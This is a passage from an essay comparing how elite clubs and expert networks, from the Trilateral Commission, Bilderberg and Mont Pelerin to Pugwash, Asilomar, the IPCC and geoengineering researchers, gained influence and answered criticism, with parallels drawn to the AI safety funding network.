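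Critics on the left found their best evidence in a report the Commission itself published. In *The Crisis of Democracy* (1975), sociologists Michel Crozier and Joji Watanuki and political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that citizens were demanding more of governments while respecting their authority less. Huntington blamed some of America's problems on "an excess of democracy" and wrote that democracies usually need some people to stay apathetic and uninvolved. Noam Chomsky, among others, took this as an admission that the elite wanted a passive public. Some members also disliked the report, and the published book included a summary of their discussion.

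That is good evidence of what Huntington thought, but not of what the Carter administration did. In 1977 Carter asked Congress to let Americans register to vote on election day, which would have increased participation. Huntington joined the National Security Council staff that year, but he worked on military strategy.

The Trilateral Commission's critics on the right included Senator Barry Goldwater, who wrote in 1979 that it was a coordinated attempt to seize political, monetary, intellectual and religious power. In the 1980 Republican primaries, opponents used George H. W. Bush's past membership against him, which may have lost him some votes. Ronald Reagan beat Bush, then chose him as his running mate. The Commission kept its access to those in power, and Reagan received it at the White House in 1984.

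The Commission was more open than Bilderberg, since it published its reports and the names of its members. People still came to see it as a shadow world government, according to the publisher's summary of Knudsen's *The Trilateral Commission and Global Governance* (2016). Publishing the names may even have strengthened that belief, because anyone could compare the list with Carter's cabinet.

### Telling influence from conspiracy

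Evidence that a group influenced a decision has to show what somebody did and give some reason to think that things would otherwise have gone differently, not just that members met beforehand and liked the result. Conspiracy theorists usually skip these steps. Secrecy makes that easier, and it also makes it hard for anyone else to supply the missing evidence.

The head of Airbus, which makes military aircraft, attended Bilderberg's 2015 meeting in Austria with NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, and the German defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen. Two weeks later, by one account that Kantor cites, Stoltenberg and von der Leyen announced that NATO needed more money and that Germany would raise its defence budget after all. Lobbying at the meeting might have contributed, but Russia's seizure of Crimea the year before had already given both of them a strong reason to want more money.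 Minutes might help to settle the matter, but outsiders don't have any.

The clubs' rules require participants to keep quiet whether or not any lobbying took place, so their silence is not evidence for either side. Conspiracy theorists are wrong to treat it as a sign of guilt, and defenders are equally wrong to argue from the fact that nobody has proved anything.

Some theories about the influence of these clubs also fit any outcome. In 2016 the former European Commission president José Manuel Barroso reportedly used Bilderberg to seek support for Kristalina Georgieva as UN secretary-general. She lost, which suggests that the group had little power. But the winner, António Guterres, had also been to Bilderberg, so a determined believer could credit the group with his victory. When the organisers invite most of the plausible candidates for a job, the success of one of them doesn't show that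 the group influenced the choice.

Secret agreements do happen. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 1996, several of Russia's richest businessmen agreed in hotel rooms to fund a campaign to keep the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, from winning the presidency. They owned much of the Russian media and used it against him. Kantor argues that if people made such a deal at Davos, they have probably made deals at Bilderberg. But the Davos deal shows only that deals at Bilderberg are possible. Writers can describe what happened at Davos because it left traces, including named participants, money and a media campaign. The deal also involved only a few men who happened to be at the Forum, and the other guests had no part in it.

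Archives can eventually settle some of these questions. *CIA plot, socialist conspiracy, or new world order?* (2003) drew on newly available records and found that Americans and Europeans had created Bilderberg together. It rejected claims that the group was a CIA plot to weaken the European left or a socialist plot against American capitalism. Gijswijt's *Informal Alliance* (2019), the first history based on Bilderberg's own archives, also rejects the stories about the CIA and a secret world government. But these findings came about half a century after the events, much too late for voters to use.

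Even careful research may not persuade people who already believe in a conspiracy. In *Globalismo* (2018), the Brazilian diplomat Paulo Roberto de Almeida reposted scholars' reviews of Knudsen's book and joked that people paranoid about globalism would be delighted to find their predictions confirmed.

A group can also have influence without secret deals. An article in The World Financial Review argues that "international consensus" has become a polite name for legitimacy, and that powerful people produce it by negotiating and promoting it. This seems right as an account of perceived legitimacy. Private meetings make the problem worse because they can hide disagreement. If ministers come home saying that serious people agree on a policy, their voters can't tell who objected or why.

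### The Club of Rome

The Club of Rome tried to influence governments through publicity. Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist, and Alexander King, a British scientist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, founded it in 1968 to study problems they thought governments were too short-sighted to handle. The Club commissioned a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find out how long economic growth could continue, and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for the work. The result, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), sold millions of copies.

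The MIT researchers built a computer model called World3, which treated the whole world as one unit and followed five main quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial output, food, pollution and the remaining stock of non-renewable resources. At each step the model used the current values to calculate the next ones. Factories used up resources and caused pollution as they produced goods, some of which went into building more factories. As the best deposits ran out, extraction took a growing share of capital and left less for investment. Eventually investment could not keep up with the machinery wearing out. Industry then shrank, farms lost fertiliser and machines, and the death rate rose.

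In the model's standard run, which assumed no major change in how the world worked, industry and population grew into the twenty-first century and then collapsed. Doubling the resources did not prevent it, because pollution then did the damage instead. Larger stocks also buy less time than one might expect when consumption grows exponentially. If a stock would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a continuous rate r, it will last only

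T = ln(1 + rS) / r

years. With growth of 4 per cent, a 250-year supply lasts about 60 years, and a 500-year supply lasts about 76. Doubling the stock therefore adds only 16 years. This is a simplification of what World3 did, but it shows why the researchers were not reassured by the thought of undiscovered mines.

Economists objected that rising prices would lead people to use less, find substitutes and invent better methods. In 1973 researchers at the University of Sussex showed that the collapse in the World3 model depended on assuming that population and industry would grow exponentially but technology would not improve in the same way. The model could avoid collapse if new discoveries, recycling and pollution control also improved by a steady percentage each year, though the researchers did not show that technology would improve that fast.

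The most interesting reply came from Latin America. In 1970 the MIT researchers presented an early version of their work in Rio de Janeiro, and some of the Latin Americans there decided to build a rival model. A team at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina, led by the geologist Amílcar Herrera, published it in 1976 as *Catastrophe or New Society?* The team rejected the MIT group's premise that physical limits were the main problem. They argued that much of humanity was already living through a catastrophe of hunger, illiteracy and early death, caused by the unequal distribution of power between and within countries.

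Herrera's team therefore built the Bariloche model to test whether the world could meet everyone's basic needs if societies organised themselves to do so, whereas World3 projected what would happen if existing patterns continued. They divided the world into the developed countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. For each region, the model allocated labour and capital among food, housing, education, other consumption and investment to maximise life expectancy. In the model, Latin America and Africa could meet their people's basic needs within a few decades, mostly with their own resources, but Asia ran into food shortages.

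The Bariloche model did not refute *The Limits to Growth*. It assumed that minerals and energy would not run short, and it could not show how the political change it required would come about. But the Bariloche team stated openly that it was describing a society it wanted. The MIT group had also made value judgments. Its model, World3, used world averages, so it could not show whether rich or poor people would have to consume less. A reader who saw only World3 might have concluded that the main question was how to stop growth, when for most Latin Americans it was who should get the benefits.

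*The Limits to Growth* influenced what people talked about far more than what governments decided, as Haas would have expected. In February 1972 Sicco Mansholt, soon to become president of the European Commission, drew on the MIT work in a letter that questioned whether Europe should pursue economic growth at all. Luckily for the Club, the 1973 oil crisis then made shortages front-page news. But governments went on pursuing growth, and the leader of the French Communists used Mansholt's letter against him.

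The critics also had an effect. The Club's second report, in 1974, divided the world into ten regions, and another in 1976 dealt with fairness between rich and poor countries. The International Labour Organization used the Bariloche model when it proposed that development should aim at basic needs. This was all possible because the MIT group had published its assumptions, so opponents could rerun its model or build their own. Openness also exposed the book to misrepresentation. For decades opponents mocked it for predicting that the world would run out of oil and metals by 2000, although it had made no such prediction. Comparisons since then have found that the standard run matched the first thirty years of data fairly well, but this is a weak test because the run predicted growth for most of those years.

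### The Mont Pelerin Society

The economist Friedrich Hayek wanted influence too, but he was prepared to wait a generation for it. In 1947 he invited 36 scholars, most of them economists, to Mont Pèlerin in Switzerland to discuss how to revive free-market liberalism at a time when most governments favoured planning. The society they founded held debates and avoided publicity. Hayek thought that politicians follow the climate of opinion, which journalists, teachers and writers create using ideas from scholars. He therefore believed that people who wanted to change policy should start with the scholars.

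Kerry Vaughan's *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* (2016) retells the best-known example. Antony Fisher, a former fighter pilot, read Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* in *Reader's Digest* and asked Hayek whether he should go into politics. Hayek told him to try to reach intellectuals instead. Fisher made money from factory-farmed chickens and in 1955 founded the Institute of Economic Affairs in London to put the free-market case to teachers, writers and others who shaped opinion. He later helped start 36 similar institutes in 18 countries. In the United States, an outside foundation paid Hayek's salary at the University of Chicago.

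In the 1970s several major economies had high inflation and high unemployment together, which the dominant economic theory had treated as nearly impossible. The free-marketeers had an alternative ready. Milton Friedman, an early member of the society, thought a thinker's main job was to keep options available until events made change unavoidable. Margaret Thatcher reportedly interrupted a Conservative policy meeting, pulled out a book by Hayek and declared, "This is what we believe." She became prime minister in 1979, and Reagan, who also listened to Friedman, won the American presidency the next year.

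Of the four clubs, this one has the strongest claim to have helped change what governments did. But much of the story comes from people inside the movement, who had reason to make it sound planned. The historian Daniel Stedman Jones, whom Vaughan quotes, thinks luck and opportunism mattered most. Without the second oil shock or the Falklands War, for example, Carter or the British Labour Party might have done better. One reader objected that Vaughan gave Hayek too much credit, and that the movement grew more like one of Hayek's spontaneous orders than a plan. The reader also noted that many free-marketeers think they lost, because American welfare spending and regulation are much larger than in 1944.

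Business also helped. Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a 2017 study by Luke Muehlhauser, suggests that the biggest reason for the movement's success may have been that its policies benefited large companies and rich people, who could afford to promote them. Critics now make the same charge of capture against the AI safety network. The movement's think tanks replied that donors had no control over what they published. Vaughan wasn't sure whether this had kept them independent, and noted that governments influenced by the movement were quick to rescue failing banks, contrary to free-market theory.

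The movement's reputation suffered most from its role in Chile, where economists trained at the University of Chicago ran economic policy for the dictator Augusto Pinochet. Supporting a regime that tortured and killed its opponents was very hard to reconcile with a philosophy of individual freedom. Critics were already attacking Friedman over Chile in the mid-1970s, but Thatcher and Reagan still won power. Many people later blamed free-market dogma for the 2008 financial crisis. By then the movement had won most of its victories, and Muehlhauser notes that no rival system was ready to replace its ideas.

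### What effective altruists took from these cases

Vaughan and Muehlhauser wrote their histories for practical use. Vaughan's essay first appeared on effectivealtruism.org and addressed "strategic movement builders". Muehlhauser had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. He chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research in mid-2016, the area where he said Open Philanthropy was most likely to use the lessons soon. People in the AI safety network therefore deliberately studied how small groups become influential. That isn't sinister in itself. Civil rights groups and businesses also study their predecessors, and both authors published their findings where critics could read them.

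Vaughan drew three main lessons from the free-marketeers: gain academic influence, offer an inspiring vision of the future, and find and support talented thinkers. Vaughan also warned about luck, co-option by rich supporters, and dogma. People who see themselves as fighting for freedom itself may, Vaughan worried, stop caring whether their policies work. Vaughan hoped that effective altruists' habit of doubting themselves would protect them from this.

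Muehlhauser looked at more fields and found that the obvious ways of building one often work, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres. The Washington fellowships fit this list, although a funder could easily have thought of them without reading any history. He also doubted that other movements could copy the free-marketeers unless their ideas happened to benefit rich people. If David Sacks is right that AI regulation helps the largest AI companies, the safety network has such backers. But the industry's current spending against regulation suggests that most of the money is on the other side.

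Vaughan and Muehlhauser both cared about perceived legitimacy. Vaughan admired the free-marketeers for winning Nobel Prizes and academic posts, which made people take them seriously. Muehlhauser used cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, as a warning. Its advocates sought publicity before they had done much science and insulted the scientists in the nearest field, who then worked to exclude them. He also described a 1980 report that told conservative legal activists to improve their moral reputation and depend less on business.

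Neither author listed normative legitimacy among the main lessons. Vaughan's warning about rich supporters comes closest, since it concerns whose interests a movement ends up serving. But neither asked whether a small group ought to change a country's policies without broader consent, or what it would owe the people affected if it succeeded. The omission is understandable in a guide to building a movement, and in 2016 the network had much less influence to justify. It is still a significant gap because Hayek's strategy was to make policies seem obvious to politicians and voters decades later, when few people would remember who had first promoted or funded them.

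In his longest case study, Muehlhauser estimated that philanthropists spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics in the late 1960s and the 1970s, and that this probably played a major part in moving authority over medical ethics from doctors to a new profession. Many doctors resented the change, and he noted that people still disagree about whether it was good. But the bioethicists also gained authority because government commissions and courts asked for their advice in public, where doctors who disagreed could argue against it.

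## How networks of scientists gained influence and answered their critics

Scientists usually claim a right to be heard because they know something that officials don't, whereas the private clubs could rely on their members' power or connections. Most members of the AI safety network make the same claim as the scientists. Critics have accused four earlier scientific networks of letting too few people, who were too alike, decide too much: the nuclear scientists of the Pugwash conferences, the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and researchers on solar geoengineering. All four changed their membership or procedures, some more willingly than others, so their histories give some evidence about whether narrow membership does harm and whether widening it helps.

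### Pugwash

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read a statement in London on behalf of eleven eminent thinkers, including Albert Einstein. It warned that the hydrogen bomb threatened the human race and called on scientists to meet to discuss how to prevent nuclear war. Two years later 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the meeting. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one of the conferences that followed.

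In *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, Kraft and Sachse (2020) call the organisation "avowedly elitist". Nobody could apply to join. A small Continuing Committee decided whom to invite, often on a colleague's recommendation, and someone invited one year might not be invited the next. Participants could not quote each other by name outside the meetings. The committee kept its distance from people it found troublesome, including Eaton, who had paid for the first meeting, and eventually Russell himself. It repeatedly refused to register Pugwash as a non-governmental organisation because it feared losing its independence, and agreed only in 1991.

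The organisers justified this by saying that scientists share a common language and can put national loyalties aside. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths, though useful ones. Participants still argued along national lines, especially in a crisis, but the idea of a common calling gave them a reason to keep coming back.

Western critics mostly objected to Pugwash's suspected political loyalties rather than its elitism. According to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), American opponents called it a Communist front, while Soviet hawks thought it served Western imperialism. The organisers responded by inviting Western scientists from across the political spectrum, including some with government connections. This seems to have worked, as Washington and London began sending their own advisers after a conference in Moscow in 1960. But it also brought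 Pugwash closer to the governments whose policies it hoped to change, and the State Department sometimes restricted what American participants could do.

Japanese scientists had a better complaint about membership. In the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates took nuclear deterrence as the starting point for discussion, whereas the Japanese wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. The Continuing Committee was unlikely to be neutral on this, because until 1962 all its members came from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which all had the bomb. A reform that year left those three countries with six of the nine seats and gave one each to Eastern Europe, Western Europe, and either India or Japan. The Indian physicist Vikram Sarabhai took the last seat, so Japan at first had none.

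It is hard to say whether this narrowness did any damage. The superpowers would not have given up their weapons at a committee's request, and a forum dominated by abolitionists would probably have lost its access to both governments. But the narrowness did mean that some of the people best able to work out how to verify abolition spent their time on other problems.

Historians also disagree about how much Pugwash achieved. British Pugwash's *Pugwash history* says the conferences contributed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* gives more of the credit for the test ban to the "Ban the Bomb" marches. It argues that Pugwash mattered most in the Soviet Union, where the state imprisoned independent peace campaigners but listened to some scientists. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) explains that gaps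 in the archives make the group's influence hard to judge.

### The idea behind the 1972 missile treaty

The political scientist Emanuel Adler made the best-known argument that arms-control experts changed policy. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), he traced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 to an American network of scientists and strategists who had concluded that defences against nuclear missiles could make war more likely.

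The idea is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The victim could still fire back with 100, which should be enough to deter the attack. Now give the attacker interceptors that can stop 100 missiles. They would be almost useless against a full attack of 1,000, but they could stop all of the weakened retaliation. If a first strike destroys a share k of the victim's M missiles, and the attacker's defences can stop D, the number that get through in retaliation is

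R = (1 − k)M − D

A country facing new interceptors would therefore want more missiles to keep R up. In a crisis, both sides would have more reason to fire first.

In Adler's account, experts developed this theory, the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower had given scientists a permanent place in the White House in 1957, when he set up a science advisory committee after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Soviet leaders were much harder to convince. In 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin still insisted to President Johnson that defending one's own people was moral. American scientists had been arguing the opposite to their Soviet colleagues at Pugwash since at least 1964, and the leader of the Soviet group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The treaty eventually limited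 each country to two sites, with 100 interceptors per site.

Governments had other reasons to limit missile defences, which were expensive and unreliable. People in Boston, Chicago and Seattle protested when the army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. In 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking the American system. Adler's theory explains why both governments came to treat defences as dangerous and not just wasteful, which cost and protest don't explain. He also left governments the decisive role. With Peter Haas, he concluded that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support the experts' ideas, according to the summary of Adler and Haas (1992) in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial*.

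The arms controllers also had rivals. Some strategists thought a nuclear war could be fought and won, and peace campaigners wanted complete disarmament. Adler describes the network as several factions that agreed on enough to oppose these rivals. Scientists who preferred disarmament supported arms control as a temporary measure, but it lasted much longer than they had hoped. The treaty did not limit warheads, and the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 by the mid-1980s. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

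An Effective Altruism Forum post about *The emergence of cooperation* describes Adler's arms control experts as "in many ways similar to the EA community" and concludes that experts can greatly influence powerful institutions through strategic action. The comparison is reasonable, but the arms control experts also held official positions, and their opponents could read and attack what they wrote.

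### Doubts about research on expert influence

Critics of the research that Haas started have raised several objections that also apply to Adler's study. According to Machoň, David Toke and Ronald Krebs said that scholars often take experts' access to decision-makers for granted. Access varied greatly even within Pugwash. Its secretary general, Joseph Rotblat, was a political outsider in Britain, while the Soviet members of his committee had direct links to the Kremlin. If officials had already decided to listen to a network, its knowledge may explain what they learned but not why they chose that network.

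*Hard Problems, Soft Answers* looks at how the same kind of network supported nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia after the Cold War. Many of the programmes from the 1990s faltered, and observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests. The experts were presumably as capable as before, so expertise alone may not have been enough to sustain the programmes.

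Toke also thought that Haas gave scientists too much credit and environmental campaigners too little. Dunlop's reply, *Epistemic Communities* (2000), partly defends Haas, pointing out that he claimed only that experts share a consensus, which they may later revise, and not that they possess the truth. For example, the scientists who warned that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer persuaded officials before anyone had confirmed the hypothesis, partly by arguing that the damage might be irreversible by the time it was confirmed. But Dunlop agrees with Toke that Haas didn't explain well how experts deal with other groups. She prefers the view of James Sebenius, who thought experts succeed by bargaining and finding allies until their coalition is large enough to win. The political scientist Karen Litfin was more sceptical, and argued that scientific information often just reinforces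 existing political conflicts.

Loose use of the term "epistemic community" makes these disputes hard to settle. In a later handbook chapter, Dunlop (2011) found 638 works that cited Haas's introduction, but few that identified a community by his four criteria. Most used the term for any group of experts who give advice. The same chapter describes a survey of American and European nuclear scientists, in which nationality and left-right political position affected the policies they preferred. The survey suggests that technical knowledge alone doesn't determine experts' advice, so it matters which experts a government invites.

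Inviting rival experts can cause serious harm, though. Dunlop cites a study by Jeremy Youde of AIDS policy in South Africa, where a "counter-epistemic community" offered the government a different account of the disease. President Thabo Mbeki listened to people who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and his government delayed effective treatment. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths. A government that consults a wider range of experts therefore still needs a way to tell which are credible.

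### Asilomar

In 1973 biologists found a practical way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. The next year a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues worldwide to suspend some of these experiments until they understood the risks. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

Nearly all the participants at the Asilomar conference were scientists, apart from some journalists and a few lawyers. Green, in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, recalls being one of five nonscientists. Another participant, writing in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), remembers only four, whose job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped.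 The lawyers were there to advise the scientists, and nobody represented the public. Roger Dworkin, one of the lawyers, later published his comments as *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978).

The organisers also kept the agenda narrow. On the first evening, the biologist David Baltimore told participants they would leave aside biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Commercial use got little attention, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique three months earlier. The organisers had a practical reason to limit the agenda, since they had only a few days and the scientists could barely agree on laboratory safety.

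The participants agreed on rules that sorted experiments by estimated danger and required stricter containment for the more dangerous ones. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Combining the two can make an accident extremely unlikely, if the safeguards fail independently. If one bacterium in a million escapes and one in 100 million of those survives, the chance that any particular bacterium does both is one in 10^14. The participants also agreed to postpone the most hazardous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these rules. The guidelines bound researchers with NIH funding but not private companies.

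Nobody has traced an outbreak to the kind of organism the scientists feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. The meeting's narrow membership therefore seems to have done little harm on the question it did address. If anything, the scientists were too cautious. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg's reluctance to say whether he regretted raising the alarm, given the public outcry and threats of regulation that followed.

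The outcry over recombinant DNA research was loudest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. The city council held crowded public hearings in the summer of 1976, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend such experiments, and appointed a review board of residents. Its members included a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of an oil business, but nobody who did research on recombinant DNA. They studied the subject for months and questioned scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. The resulting city law also covered private companies, which the NIH guidelines did not.

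The residents reached much the same conclusion as the scientists and closed a gap they had left. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical risk if they have enough time and hear from experts who disagree. But it comes from only one board, in a city with an unusual number of universities. Harvard lost several months of research because of the delay.

In 1978 the federal health secretary, Joseph Califano, also enlarged the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and reserved seats for people who knew about law, public attitudes, the environment and public health. He also required local safety committees to include outsiders. In the 1980s the federal committee took up human gene therapy, one of the subjects that Baltimore had set aside, and began reviewing proposed trials in public. Scientists were less keen on regulation by Congress. Members introduced more than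 a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed.

In *Taking responsibility*, the historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy lies more in its model of scientific self-regulation than in its particular rules. He had made a related argument with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on gene editing in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They wrote that scientists keep invoking a mythical "Asilomar-in-memory" when they should be rethinking how science relates to democracy. They wanted deliberation to cover what kind of future people want, who would benefit, whom to trust, and how to keep decisions provisional.

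Their criticism seems right about gene therapy and commerce. The public had views on both, and leaving them off the agenda only postponed the arguments. Yi (2025) shows that by the late 1970s disputes about regulation, patents and scientific competition increasingly overshadowed those about safety. It is less clear that discussing weapons would have helped. The Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time, in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972, and inviting a wider range of people to the California meeting would not have exposed that.

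For the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting, the historian Luis Campos and the biologist Drew Endy brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar in February 2025, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. This time biological weapons were on the agenda. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that Campos opened the meeting with three rival accounts of 1975: that scientists governed themselves responsibly, that they disrupted their own work for no good reason, and that an "elitist, exclusionary and self-serving" group tried to avoid outside regulation.

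The accounts can be reconciled, because the scientists may have taken the danger seriously and also hoped to keep legislators away. Katja Grace, who studied the conference for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered both legal liability and future legislation, according to her study's contents page.

Some of the technical assumptions of 1975 also no longer hold. Rules that depend on keeping organisms inside a laboratory do not work for organisms that people intend to release. Caltech researcher John Marken told NPR reporter Greenfieldboyce (2025) about engineered bacteria that could live in concrete and repair its cracks.

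### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Climate scientists also began with a small network. In 1986 two UN agencies and an international council of scientists set up a seven-member advisory group on greenhouse gases. Several governments, especially the US government, did not want so few independent scientists telling them what to do about fossil fuels. In 1988 they backed a new body, the IPCC, whose members are governments. It assesses published science rather than doing its own research. Governments and other organisations nominate experts to write the assessments, and an elected bureau chooses among them.

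Governments have the most control over the short summary for policymakers, which their delegates approve line by line, by consensus. The scientists who wrote the full report attend the approval sessions and can refuse wording that contradicts it.

Requiring governments to approve the summary has sometimes corrected a bias among the experts. In a chapter for the IPCC's 1995 assessment, economists estimated the cost of deaths from climate change using what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Poor people can pay less, so the chapter valued a life in a poor country at about a fifteenth of one in a rich country. Delegates from developing countries and campaigners objected. The economists wouldn't change the chapter, but the summary that governments approved said there was no consensus on how to value lives across countries. The economists knew more about the method than the delegates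 did, but whether to use it for this purpose was a moral question.

Governments have also used their control to protect themselves. In 2014 they deleted most of a section on international climate agreements from one summary. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped to write it, put the cut at about three-quarters of the text and complained that delegates made it because they feared weakening their position in negotiations. The full chapter survived, but far fewer people read it than the summary. Line-by-line approval makes it difficult for governments to disown the science afterwards, but it also lets any of them fight to remove an inconvenient sentence.

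The panel's biggest embarrassment was a claim in its 2007 assessment that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim appeared in a part of the report that governments hadn't approved line by line. It came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine interview. A reviewer had asked for better evidence, but the date stayed in. When an Indian government report disputed the glaciers' rapid retreat in 2009, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The panel admitted the mistake in January 2010, two months after hackers published thousands of climate scientists' emails.

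More public participation probably wouldn't have caught this error. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist working on a different part of the same assessment, said he had warned colleagues about the claim in 2006. The authors needed to listen to other experts already working on the assessment, and to critics they were inclined to dismiss.

The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. In August 2010 the council reported that the assessment process had been successful overall but needed stronger management and review. It recommended that editors make sure authors answer reviewers' comments, that authors stop expressing high confidence in vague statements, and that the chair serve only one term. It also noted that the panel had no conflict-of-interest policy.

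The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, along with a procedure for correcting errors. Authors must now disclose relevant interests, and a committee decides what to do about them. The policy treats strong opinions differently from conflicts of interest, because somebody who sincerely holds a view may have nothing to gain from it. This is sensible, but it means the policy can't prevent a panel from consisting of people who agree with each other. The IPCC also set up an executive committee, as the reviewers had advised, but left out the independent outsiders they had wanted on it.

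Authorship has changed more gradually. The table gives the IPCC's own figures for the authors it selected.

| Assessment | Authors from developing countries and economies in transition | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth (2013–14) | 37% | 21% |
| Sixth (2021–23) | 44% | 33% |
| Seventh (authors chosen in 2025) | 51% | 46% |

These shares count who was appointed but don't measure how much influence they had. Authors from poorer countries often have less time, money and staff for this unpaid work, and they have to assess a literature written mostly by researchers in rich countries.

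Government membership in the IPCC may have changed its agenda more than these new authors did. Small island states had argued for years that the usual target of 2°C of warming would leave some of them uninhabitable. In the 2015 Paris negotiations, they got countries to agree to pursue efforts to stay within 1.5°C and to ask the IPCC for a report on that limit, which relatively few scientists had studied until then. The report, published in 2018, found substantially greater harm at 2°C than at 1.5°C. Because they were members, countries with very little scientific capacity were able to get experts to answer a question that mattered to them.

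### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Few researchers would discuss it publicly until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen argued that they should study it. Four years later the journalist Eli Kintisch called the small group that dominated the subject the "geoclique". Critics such as the philosopher Clive Hamilton complained that the same few scientists kept turning up as researchers, expert witnesses, writers of official reports and advisers to rich donors. David Keith and Ken Caldeira, the best known of them, helped distribute several million dollars of Bill Gates's money for research.

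Geoengineering was such a new field that it was bound to be small, and its leading members generally said that they wanted public oversight. In 2010, about 175 people met at Asilomar to discuss rules for research, at a conference deliberately modelled on the 1975 meeting there. The choice of venue didn't reassure those who thought the original meeting had been too exclusive, and neither did the fact that the head of the organising body had earlier worked for a company that hoped to make money from fertilising the ocean.

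Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, turned these complaints into a practical problem. Keith, Frank Keutsch and their colleagues planned to send a balloon about 20 kilometres up, release at most two kilograms of a mineral dust such as chalk, and fly back through the plume to measure how the particles behaved. That amount posed no physical danger. The programme's donors included Gates and Open Philanthropy, the AI safety network's largest funder.

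In 2019 Harvard appointed an independent, US-based advisory committee to review the project. The team then arranged a June 2021 flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test the equipment without releasing any particles. No one consulted the Saami, an Indigenous people of the region, before they learned of the plan. In February 2021 the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee asking it to stop the flight. They called the technology too dangerous to develop, feared that it would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and objected that the committee had no members from Sweden or from the people affected.

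The committee recommended in March that Harvard suspend the flight until it had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled it. Harvard never rescheduled the flight, and in March 2024 it announced that the project was over.

Earlier consultation might have saved the experiment, but even an honest consultation could have ended in the same refusal, because the Saami Council opposed the whole line of research, not just the way Harvard had gone about it. Who had the right to refuse is harder to settle. The balloon test would have done the Saami no physical harm, and a rule that let every community near a launch site block research would stop a great deal of useful science. But a technology that changes the climate affects everyone, and small early experiments may be the only stage at which people without much power can object effectively. Researchers who hope for a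 say in decisions about the world's climate can't reasonably treat consent as a local matter of balloon safety.

The decision didn't stop geoengineering. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without asking permission, and the Mexican government then announced a ban. Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million from investors in 2025. Harvard had at least appointed reviewers and followed their advice, so the cancellation ended one of the more accountable projects while less accountable ones went ahead. The Saami Council isn't to blame for that outcome, but it shows a limit of asking only cooperative scientists to accept outside control.

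Other researchers tried to widen the field. Since 2018 the Degrees Initiative, another recipient of Open Philanthropy money, has paid scientists in developing countries to study how solar geoengineering would affect rainfall, crops and health where they live. Some critics see this as a way to recruit supporters for the technology. The funding does let those countries produce their own evidence, and they haven't become noticeably more willing to go along with the technology. When Switzerland proposed a UN expert group on the subject in 2024, African governments were among those that instead wanted an agreement not to use solar geoengineering. Switzerland withdrew its proposal.

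### How far these cases generalise

Four famous cases can show what expert networks are able to achieve, but not what they usually achieve. People remember Pugwash and Asilomar partly because somebody listened to them. Historians are much less likely to study networks that raised a false alarm, or a true one that everyone ignored. Cross similarly criticized the research as a whole for relying heavily on single case studies of scientists, with little comparison between them.

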